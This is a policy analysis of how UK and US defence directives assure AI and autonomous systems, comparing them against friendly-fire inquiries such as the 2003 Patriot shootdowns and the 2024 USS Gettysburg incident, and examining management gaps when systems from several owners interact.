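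On safety, teams must analyse the risks specific to AI and include them in the wider safety case. The analysis should cover the predictable behaviour of whatever the AI interacts with, in both friendly and hostile conditions. In the valley example, that would include a position reporter that keeps sending an old position. This is the closest the directive comes to the missing check, but it is worded as a "should" rather than a "must".

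The ministry accepts that some AI will be too complex or unpredictable to assure, and teams must not adopt it. But a system may be able to tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable. The ministry's example of AI replacing human judgement is route planning, where a team could argue that the risk is no greater than with human planners. Re-tasking a drone is similar, since the next order can correct a bad choice. Assurance must also cover behaviour outside the operational design domain, and teams must think carefully about whether a failing system should stop safely or keep working. Clearance software that had lost the patrol's position would do best to refuse clearance to fire, while a drone that had lost contact might reasonably finish its search.

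### The safety standards beneath the directive

JSP 936 relies on two Defence Standards for safety engineering. The 2023 version of Defence Standard 00-056 sets requirements for managing the safety of a defence system and defines "safe" as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm". Defence Standard 00-055, from 2021, deals with the safety of "programmable elements", which include software. It covers machine learning but not other kinds of AI, so a team using a planner built on logical rules, for example, might have to work out additional safety requirements for itself.

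The directive connects the two levels. For example, if engineers analysing the clearance software find that it treats a missing position report as proof that no patrol is near, they must report this hazard to the people responsible for the safety of the whole command post, who work under 00-056. Those people might then require the software to refuse every shot when a report is missing. The software team would have to show, under 00-055, that its program meets the new requirement.

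Both standards are about safety, so they assign no value to the shots that the brigade loses by refusing. JSP 936 requires a broader kind of dependability. The analysis also depends on where engineers draw the system's boundary. If they draw it around the command post, the battalion's position reporter falls outside the system, and their analysis may leave out its fault.

### Putting JSP 936 into practice

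By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated a RAISO, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public summary of their annual statements, describes the work as "at a formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The biggest difficulty in all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. The organisations had also not finished turning high-level policy into guidance for particular uses.

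According to the summary, RAISOs also make sure that others have processes for "system-level assurance", testing and deployment, but are not responsible for this work themselves. The ministry concluded from organisations' self-assessments that governance matches the level of AI activity, which provides little evidence about whether any particular system is dependable.

Guidance has followed slowly. The ministry planned to develop Part 2 of *JSP 936* during 2024. Its toolkit for assessing ethical risk exists, but was not public in mid-2025. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, which helps the armed forces adopt AI, published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook's templates. A "model card" records a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. Since this gives too little context, a "system card" records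 the environment and risks of the system in which the model works. Developers are supposed to repeat the assurance process as the system changes. The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

A system card could help in the valley by listing the tracking service's dependence on position reports. But the contractor would have to know which other systems read its map, and the squadron would have to report changes to Drone B. Contracts may need to change too. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a brief from the American think tank CSIS, recommends redesigning them to fit how AI works.

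The Defence AI Centre's testing service, the AI Model Arena, went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. Before the launch, the blogger amahmud described it as a way to test models' performance, reliability, robustness and security against JSP 936. In their June letter, the ministry's leaders said they would also explore with the AI Security Institute, a government research body, how to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". Such tests can identify poor models before anyone buys them, but they can't detect a missing check between two organisations. The same leaders want "swarms" of AI-enabled uncrewed systems, in which AI would constantly interact with other AI. Paragraph 65 covers that situation only as a recommendation ("should").

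Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026) is a structured review of how practical the directive's requirements are. It identifies eight areas of difficulty, including whether evidence and argument are adequate. PulseAugur's machine-written summary of the paper, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, also lists human-AI interaction and ethics. According to the summary, Cockburn and Farrow see the directive as a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. Reviewing requirements can show which ones are hard to follow, but not how many projects have struggled with them. Still, the paper's conclusion agrees with what the RAISOs reported from inside the ministry.

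### US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone switches it on, can choose and attack targets with no more input from a person. The directive's purpose was to make unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. It listed human error, coding errors, cyber attacks and degraded communications among the possible causes, so it covered weapon failures caused by network failures.

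The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require a person to control it by hand. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so the requirement can apply to very different weapons, but it gives engineers little to measure.

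Other requirements are more precise. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, and one on an uncrewed vehicle must not choose new targets if it loses communications. This last rule specifies safe behaviour after a network failure more exactly than anything in JSP 936.

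Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems don't need this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend a base against a sudden mass attack. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. After approval, commanders and operators must still use these weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

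On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, but the department appears not to have published an update by early December, when it was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. The memorandum also bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). This is in effect an availability requirement on suppliers.

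Commentators disagree about how much the update should change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further by proposing to treat the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. The proposal matters for networks like the valley's, where the artillery piece may be simple while software elsewhere makes the important choices.

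### Gaps in the US software rules

Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover everything an American office needs to plan when buying AI. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main procedure for buying software. They asked whether its rules make clear enough to a programme office what to write down, who is responsible and when to decide.

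The study compares two hypothetical programmes. The first, Targeting AI, resembles the valley's clearance software. It combines images, radar and intercepted signals, then recommends targets to a person, and it runs close to the fighting, where connections are intermittent. The second is a conventional flight planner. The study takes both programmes through the planning phase and, at five points, grades the guidance in about 20 policy documents as explicit, partial or absent.

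| Concern | Grade for Targeting AI | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | No minimum standard for data provenance, labels or versions |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | Direct guidance on AI, mostly in supplementary documents |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking data, model and software in each release |
| Management after release | Partial | No clear trigger for retraining |
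| Human oversight | Partial | Principles, but no standard review or decision criteria |

Even the one explicit grade depends on supplementary guidance. An office that read only the core instructions might test a learned model as though it always gave the same answer to the same input. Poor traceability could also leave investigators unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from hacked code, poisoned data, a compromised model or a faulty outside component. Lugo and Davis recommend a special route for AI within the existing pathway and more detailed planning documents.

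The flight planner is a useful comparison because the same rules were generally adequate for it in the areas the study compared, which suggests that the gaps come from AI and not just from vague rules. However, one analyst assigned all the grades, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. Both programmes were imaginary, and the study stops before development begins. Each also had a single programme office, which makes the test easier than it would be with six owners. The pathway does require plans to test interoperability, but from the point of view of the programme buying the software.

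### Checking the valley against both directives

For a fair comparison, suppose all six owners belong to one country, first the United Kingdom and then the United States. The five requirements set earlier for the valley would fare as follows.

| Requirement | JSP 936 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Positions never look fresher than they are | Doesn't apply to the position reporter, which has no AI. A tracking service with AI must handle expected bad inputs | Doesn't apply, because neither part is a weapon |
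| 2. No shot within 500 metres of a friendly circle | AI must have limits, but the team chooses them | Limits an autonomous weapon to the intended area, but exempts unguided shells |
| 3. Confirming sightings use different means of fixing position | Recommends identifying alternative sources when AI advises an operator | Exempts unarmed drones |
| 4. Clearances lapse after two minutes | Allows a time limit as one way to restrict AI | Limits an autonomous weapon to the intended time, but exempts unguided shells |
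| 5. No change of message format without a joint check | Requires new tests when the AI changes, or its host system changes substantively | Requires new tests when a weapon's software changes |

The American directive would barely apply to this network because the drones carry no weapons, the battery fires ordinary shells and a human crew operates the guns. Even if software at the command post cleared every shot, a person would still fire the guns, though without being able to see the target or the patrol. JSP 936 covers much more of the network because it applies to AI whether or not a weapon is attached. But the accident started with an ordinary programming mistake in a device without AI.

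Neither directive requires any of the following for the network as a whole:

- One person who accepts its risk. RAISOs must make sure that their organisations capture risks from other AI projects, but each does so for one organisation.
- A target for its overall performance. If each of six parts worked in 99% of engagements and they failed independently, all six would work in only about 94%, so every owner could meet its target while the network missed the brigade's.
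- Notice to the other owners before a change. The squadron can retest Drone B thoroughly and still break the tracking service.
- Evidence that sources which confirm each other can fail separately. Two drones that use the same satellite signal could pass every test of either one.
- A new assessment of the whole when a member joins or leaves. JSP 936 does require a fresh look at human control when the context of use changes.
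- A plan for the other members when one withdraws. Under JSP 936, an owner must take AI out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. If that AI is the tracking service, everyone else loses the map.

A British brigade could close some of these gaps by declaring the whole network to be the "system" that JSP 936 describes. It would then have to name a responsible person, define the network's operating context and analyse its failures. It would also need test results and notice of changes from the squadron, the contractor and the ally, but the directive gives it no authority to demand them.

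## What accident investigations show about networked forces

JSP 936 and Directive 3000.09 both leave gaps between owners. Friendly fire inquiries show what can go wrong in those gaps, because investigators have to follow a failure from one organisation to the next. Detailed public records exist for incidents involving three kinds of US forces: Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003, fighters over northern Iraq in 1994 and a cruiser in the Red Sea in 2024. All the aircraft lost had crews, and people took part in the decisions to fire, so these cases provide evidence about networks and automation, but only indirect evidence about machines that choose their own actions.

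### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Patriot is a US Army air defence system whose computer classifies what its radar detects. Hawley, an Army psychologist, described it in an essay for the think tank CNAS (2017) as one of the first American systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat. It is closer to automated than autonomous by the Ministry of Defence's definitions, because it applies pre-programmed criteria. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had the job of stopping ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

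Late on 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry. They interrogated it electronically and got no reply. They then fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed, and killed both airmen.

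The interrogation used identification friend or foe (IFF), in which one side sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on the aircraft answers. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend. Silence is weak evidence of an enemy, because it can also come from a broken transponder or a missing code. Here both sides had a problem:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Some power failures triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew didn't know. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before engine start and found it working.
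- The battery could interrogate in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

If the whole transponder had lost power, it would probably not have replied in either Mode 1 or Mode 4, so Mode 1 would not have served as a backup for Mode 4 in that case.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. The British board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated rather than controlled by a machine. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

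The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. Planners set the return route without allowing for where the Patriot batteries were. A crew could follow the procedure for failed IFF only if they knew it had failed. The board listed eight contributory factors, spread across the air force, the US Army and the airspace planners.

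The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination over airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a live check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. American investigators put more weight on the transponder. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported their finding that the Patriot crew had followed procedure and had not been negligent. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause.

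### Two batteries agree on the same mistake

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, based on a military summary. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also identified the jet as a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two launches.

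The summary doesn't explain why the operators mistook a plane for a faster-moving missile. But both batteries used Patriot equipment, which had a known tendency to misclassify aircraft, and the second was looking at a track that headquarters had already labelled, so their agreement was weaker evidence than two independent sightings would have been. Requirement 3 for the valley, that confirming sightings use different means of fixing position, guards against a similar mistake, but it would need to be extended to cover a target's identity as well as its position.

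### Why one error in 20,000 was too many

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success, since Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas and none did any damage. It also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents, one of which was an American aircraft firing on a Patriot battery.

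The first problem was Mode 4 identification, which "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The task force was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. The second was that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships lacked the links and software to share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Officials tended to assume that this sharing took place. The third was that Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot had nine missiles to engage amid about 41,000 coalition sorties.

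These numbers make a low error rate misleading. US batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but they made only 11 engagements in the whole war, so 18% of their engagements hit friendly aircraft. The same problem arises in the valley. If 2,000 lorries pass for every rocket launcher, and recognition software mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher, two of every three launchers it reports will be lorries, even if it never misses a real one. A requirement for clearing the battery to fire should therefore limit the share of reported targets that are wrong, as well as the share of vehicles misread.

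The Army already knew about the misclassification from operational tests, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army had handled human performance in the system. Software upgrades did not fully fix it, and warnings did not reach the training courses. Crews learned instead to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Army investigators criticised the training as "rote drills". Hawley argues that designers had automated most of the job and left the rest to operators, without working out what the rest was or whether people could do it.

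The task force recommended fixing Mode 4, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving the shared picture and giving operators more control. An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) went further and advised running the system manually. It's unclear how much control a crew could exercise in the time available. The British board found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado, while Hawley puts it at under ten seconds. They may have measured from different starting points. In a minute, a crew might query headquarters or see the track change as the aircraft turned. The British board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado.

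Fixes were slow to work. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley's team saw dropped tracks, lost connections and simulated friendly-fire losses like those of 2003. Evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new version than the Army's standard provided. Hawley had recommended the training changes, so he had a stake in this argument, but the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about operators.

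### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

In 1994 a coalition was protecting the Kurds of northern Iraq and enforcing a no-fly zone there. On 14 April two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the zone, killing all 26 people aboard. An AWACS, a large radar aircraft carrying a team of air controllers, was supposed to keep the fighters informed. GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the Air Force inquiry and interviewed more than 160 people for its review, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

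| Part | What it knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk crews | Couldn't hear the fighters, which used another radio frequency | Kept using the Mode 1 code for outside the zone |
| F-15 pilots | Had no warning of friendly helicopters and got no consistent IFF reply | Made one visual pass each, lasting two to four seconds, then fired |
| AWACS crew | Knew the Black Hawks were in the zone, and had friendly IFF signals on their equipment | Did not tell the F-15 pilots, who twice reported unknown contacts |
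| Commander's representative on the AWACS | Heard that the pilots were going to look, and had authority to stop them | Did not intervene, because he didn't expect them to fire so soon |
| Planners | Knew that helicopter schedules were uncertain | Wrote "as required" in the daily flight order instead of times |

The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds, partly because Black Hawks with side-mounted fuel tanks resemble Hinds with side-mounted weapons. When he asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman answered "Tally two". The wingman later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters.

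The president of the Air Force inquiry blamed the missing IFF reply on the helicopters' wrong code. A later Air Force analysis found that, with the settings the lead pilot described, some of the interrogations should have shown a reply whatever the code. Investigators never explained why they didn't. Tests found no relevant fault in the lead fighter's equipment, and the crash had destroyed one helicopter's transponder. Some equipment may therefore have failed, but the AWACS received the helicopters' signals at the same time, so the network as a whole had the information that the pilots lacked.

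It stayed there partly because the rules were inconsistent. Fighters were supposed to search the zone before any other aircraft entered, yet the Army helicopters served a base inside it and flew when needed. Black Hawk pilots routinely kept using the outside code inside the zone, and said nobody had told them it was wrong. The air commander had full operational control of the fighters and the AWACS but only tactical control of the helicopters. One order addressed the danger by requiring pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the commander's representative. The F-15 pilots did not report theirs, although the director of air operations had repeated the order about a week earlier, after other F-15 pilots at first ignored an instruction to break off.

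Officials disagreed about how far up the chain of command the blame should go. The inquiry's president described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the top. An Air Force task force identified two breakdowns in individual performance, one by the AWACS crew and one by the pilots. Commanders told GAO about poor discipline among F-15 pilots and a rivalry with F-16 pilots, two of whom were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The helicopters posed no threat, and the fighters had time to refuel and come back. GAO thought the inquiry would have been more complete if it had included this evidence, but could not say whether a call to the commander's representative would have changed the outcome.

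In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational scholar, offered a different explanation, which he called "practical drift". Rules written for a whole operation rarely fit each unit's daily work, so each unit adapts them. These adaptations work while the units have little to do with each other. When events suddenly bring the units together, each assumes that the others still follow the original rules. The helicopters' code and frequency fit this description well, since both were harmless on every earlier flight.

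In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey treat the same accident as a failure of control. In their model, each level of an organisation must enforce safety limits on the level below, and an accident means that control was inadequate somewhere. McCarthy later applied this method to the Tornado in an MIT thesis, looking for flaws in control and interaction as well as broken components. Snook's and Leveson's accounts are compatible but lead to different requirements. Snook's suggests regularly comparing what units do with what the rules say, while Leveson's suggests naming, for each limit, who enforces it and how they would learn of a breach.

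Commanders put helicopter flight times into the daily order within 24 hours. They also changed the rules of engagement and defined the AWACS crew's duties more precisely. An Air Force team later made about 140 recommendations.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet and the other narrowly missed. Both crew members of the destroyed jet ejected. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group, which Houthi forces had just attacked with drones and cruise missiles.

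The cruiser's links and identification equipment had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF display failed intermittently, and The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift came on duty without knowing about the fault. The new shift saw the returning jets as unknown contacts. The group had also re-tasked some strike aircraft to hunt drones, which surprised the cruiser's captain, and observers aboard believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Mistakes in re-tasking do less harm than mistakes in the valley's other delegated decision, but a change that doesn't reach everyone can mislead the people who authorize fire.

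After the first shots, someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us". The officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The delay probably didn't cause either launch, since both came within about a minute, but the cruiser had targeted a third jet.

Investigators held the captain responsible. They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose, and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasises this lack of joint training and doesn't mention the equipment. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a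 cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting deficiencies in the ships' combat system. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. Neither directive creates a risk owner for a whole network, whose job would be to make that assessment.

### Tracing the faults to requirements

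The terms that Avižienis and colleagues defined make the four losses easier to compare. Several faults contributed to each loss, and the table traces one fault for each.

| Loss | Fault | Error | Failure | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | IFF could lose power without a cockpit warning | Patriot computer classified the aircraft as a missile | Battery fired on a friend | Warn the crew of every IFF failure: **missing** |
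| F/A-18 | Not published; Patriot had a known classification weakness | Two batteries and headquarters held the same false track | Headquarters ordered a launch | Confirm a target by independent means: **apparently missing** |
| Black Hawks | Daily order gave no helicopter flight times | Pilots believed no friendly aircraft were in the zone | Fighters fired on friends | Fighters enter first, but helicopters fly as required: **contradictory** |
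| Gettysburg's F/A-18 | IFF system worked intermittently | Friendly jets appeared as unknown contacts | Cruiser fired on a friend | Report equipment faults to those who rely on it: **unmet** |

In both the Tornado and Gettysburg accidents, people relied on identification equipment without knowing that it had failed. The valley's five requirements cover old positions but not unreported failures of identification equipment, so a sixth is needed. Any owner that loses a means of identification must tell everyone who relies on it, and the command post must repeat the warning at each change of shift.

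### Whether such accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures interact in ways that nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be rare. Extra safeguards can make things worse by adding interactions.

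Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, applied this argument to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He measured the danger of an autonomous weapon by the damage it could do before a person regained control. A software flaw is present in every copy, so a whole fleet might attack its own side, whereas a tired operator makes one mistake at a time. He therefore favoured keeping a person in the loop who could stop a malfunctioning weapon.

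The Gettysburg's IFF problem, which other ships shared, supports Scharre's point about copies. The Patriot cases give less reason for confidence in the remedy. Crews were present and could have held fire, but their training gave them little reason to doubt the computer. Experiments can measure this kind of over-trust in automation more directly than accident investigations can.

The cases fit Perrow's theory only in part. The second Patriot battery does fit, because it was a safeguard that made an error more convincing. But Mode 4 had performed badly in exercises, tests had revealed the misclassification, and the Gettysburg's crew had seen the IFF display fail. People could have acted on all three warnings without foreseeing the exact combination of failures.

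Researchers on "high-reliability organisations", among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, replied to Perrow by pointing to organisations, including aircraft carriers, that run dangerous technology but rarely have serious accidents. They attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks, prompt reporting of small faults and a willingness to let the best-informed person decide, whatever their rank. The Gettysburg's crew lacked several of these, so the accident doesn't refute the theory. But it suggests that the theory is difficult to apply to a system of systems, because such habits take time together to develop and Drone B may join the valley network for only an afternoon.

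*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the high-reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. A related paper, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015), criticises the debate for confusing reliability with safety. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was reliable by its own specification, because the crew followed their rules and the missile worked, but it was unsafe because it killed two allies.

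### What the inquiries can't count

Four losses are too few to estimate how often networks fail, and they may not be typical. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) count 25 British and American deaths from friendly fire between 21 March and 30 April 2003. Patriot caused three of them. Air losses also leave better records, such as flight data and radio tapes, than many other losses do.

Hindsight affects the findings too. The F-15 wingman told GAO, "We should have taken another pass", but had felt comfortable with the decision at the time. Investigators who know the outcome look for deviations from the rules and find them. They less often check how many safe flights had the same deviations. In this case, the Black Hawks evidently used the wrong code routinely.

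Secrecy also limits the available evidence. The Defense Science Board's full report remains classified, and the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions about the Gettysburg. The Department of Defense would not let GAO interview the officers who had handled the 1994 disciplinary cases.

The largest gap in the inquiries is how many losses automation prevented. Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles provide some evidence, but nobody knows how many of those missiles would have killed anyone, or how many a crew working manually would have stopped. Without those figures, the inquiries can't show whether giving operators more control would prevent more deaths among friendly aircrew than it would cause on the ground.

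## Management problems when autonomous systems from different owners interact

In all four friendly-fire losses, people could have looked up what the others' equipment and crews were supposed to do. The Patriot computer applied preset criteria, and the helicopter and fighter crews had written orders, although the orders conflicted. An autonomous system chooses its own next action, so the owners of neighbouring systems can't look that action up in a procedure.

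Axelsson (2020), in *Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory*, separates hazards that belong to one member from hazards that arise between members. Hazards between members can come from members joining or leaving, from what passes over a defined connection, from contact outside any such connection (a collision, for example), or from competition for a shared resource. An "interoperability hazard" occurs when the receiver takes information to mean something the sender did not intend. An owner can deal with its own system's hazards alone, but owners must agree on how to deal with hazards between systems, and six management problems make that agreement difficult.

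### Nobody owns the interface

A supplier's contract usually covers only its own product, so the work of making two products behave well together can be left out of both suppliers' budgets. This can happen with any pair of products, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of products. The valley's six parts form 15 pairs, and 40 software applications would form 780.

In July 2025, during a US Navy trial off California, an autonomous boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats. Reuters obtained videos and checked them against the coastline and a hull marking, so the collision is well established, but its cause is less certain. One unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including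 breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes the moving boat as travelling at high speed and hitting a wave. A video can't show whether the boat's sensors missed the obstacle or a command never arrived.

Two people told Reuters that the Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the trials, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, an autonomy software supplier. The pause doesn't prove that L3Harris's software was at fault, and the company stood by its product's safety.

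A helmsman who saw a stalled vessel ahead would steer around it even if the two vessels' radios were incompatible. An uncrewed boat will do so only if a supplier has built avoidance into its software and connected that software to the boat's sensors and rudder.

The valley's drones could also fail to cooperate even if neither had a fault. Suppose the regiment and the squadron each install software that sends their drone to whichever half of the valley has gone unobserved longest, and both programs use the same map from the tracking service. The drones start over the northern half, so the southern half becomes overdue and both fly south. A few minutes later both return north, and the brigade gets only one drone's coverage from the two. Testing either drone alone would reveal no fault, and only someone responsible for both could require them to take different halves.

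### Owners update software on their own schedules

Requirement 5 for the valley forbids a change of message format without a joint check, but retraining a learned model can change its behaviour while the messages look the same. Suppose Drone B labels certain vehicles "launcher, 0.9", and nine out of ten vehicles with that label are launchers. The squadron then retrains the model to watch its airfield better, and afterwards only seven in ten are. The format hasn't changed, so the update passes the joint check. But if the command post's software accepts every vehicle with this label, the share of wrong identifications rises from 10% to 30%. This is one of Axelsson's interoperability hazards. The contractor could catch it by running each new version on the same set of recorded videos and comparing the labels with the known answers.

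Owners may also decline an update. In 2024, during the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis, a warship's captain delayed installing AI-based software because of uncertainty about using it in combat. A Navy officer described the case to Steckler (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment study *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. Steckler attributes the captain's distrust to a lack of doctrine and training. The caution was reasonable, but such delays mean partners can't assume that all ships of a class behave alike, so they need to know which version each ship runs.

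### Goals and rules of engagement conflict

Systems in a network still serve their owners' goals, and Axelsson warns that they may put their own benefit before their commitments to the network. The US Army's Shadow drone shows how much difference an owner can make. Infantry brigades used it for surveillance, and a former operator told Steckler that they considered it a "valued asset". The Army later paired it with Apache helicopters, whose units saw it as "just a liability". The drone took a long time to launch, couldn't fly in some weather that Apaches could, and gave busy pilots more to do. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, yet the Army continued the pairing until 2025. Steckler served in one of the squadrons involved, and the account is partly a complaint.

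Human drone operators can argue over the radio when their goals conflict. The owner of an autonomous drone ranks its goals in software in advance, and the other owners may discover the ranking only when two goals conflict. For example, drone B might leave a launcher in the middle of an engagement because its software gives higher priority to a possible threat to the airfield.

Rules of engagement, which set out when forces may attack, can conflict too. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for clearance to attack in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. In the valley, a clearance lapses after two minutes. If the ally's rules required a five-minute legal check after each clearance, every clearance would expire before the battery could fire, though neither rule is unreasonable. Officers would probably notice after the first lost shot, but clearance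 software might keep issuing permissions that no gun crew could use, unless someone had made it track what happened to them. Steckler adds that the United States still lacks rules of engagement for autonomous systems, and that it is unclear whether a machine can act in "self-defense".

### Authority is unclear at handover or after a lost link

Weeks before the Navy's collision, a support boat was towing another BlackSea drone boat when the drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Its captain was thrown into the water but declined medical attention after being rescued, according to four people who spoke to Reuters. A crew towing an ordinary boat can see that nobody is at the controls, but software may still control an autonomous boat's engine. The tow is safe only if someone has disabled that control and told the towing crew. Reuters did not report whether anyone was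 responsible for doing so.

Lost communications can create the same doubt without a planned handover. Suppose Drone A loses contact over the gorge, and three units make sensible assumptions that can't all be right: the regiment expects it to fly home, the brigade expects it to keep watching its launcher, and the squadron's software treats the airspace as empty and sends Drone B into it.

If the link drops, some Ukrainian drones continue towards a target the pilot has already selected. This helps against jamming, but it means cutting the link no longer stops the attack. Directive 3000.09 limits what armed uncrewed vehicles may attack after losing communications, but the valley's drones are unarmed. Their owners could agree that a drone that loses its link stays in its orbit for five minutes, climbs to a fixed height and then flies home by a fixed route. This would make its movements easier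 to predict while nobody could request its flight plan.

### No risk owner sees the whole risk

The Pentagon began its Replicator programme in 2023 to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025. It had delivered only hundreds by then, most of them Switchblades, small aircraft that carry a warhead into the target. Different offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and its munition. Two officials involved told Steckler that such bureaucratic hurdles were a key cause of the shortfall, though limited manufacturing capacity also contributed.

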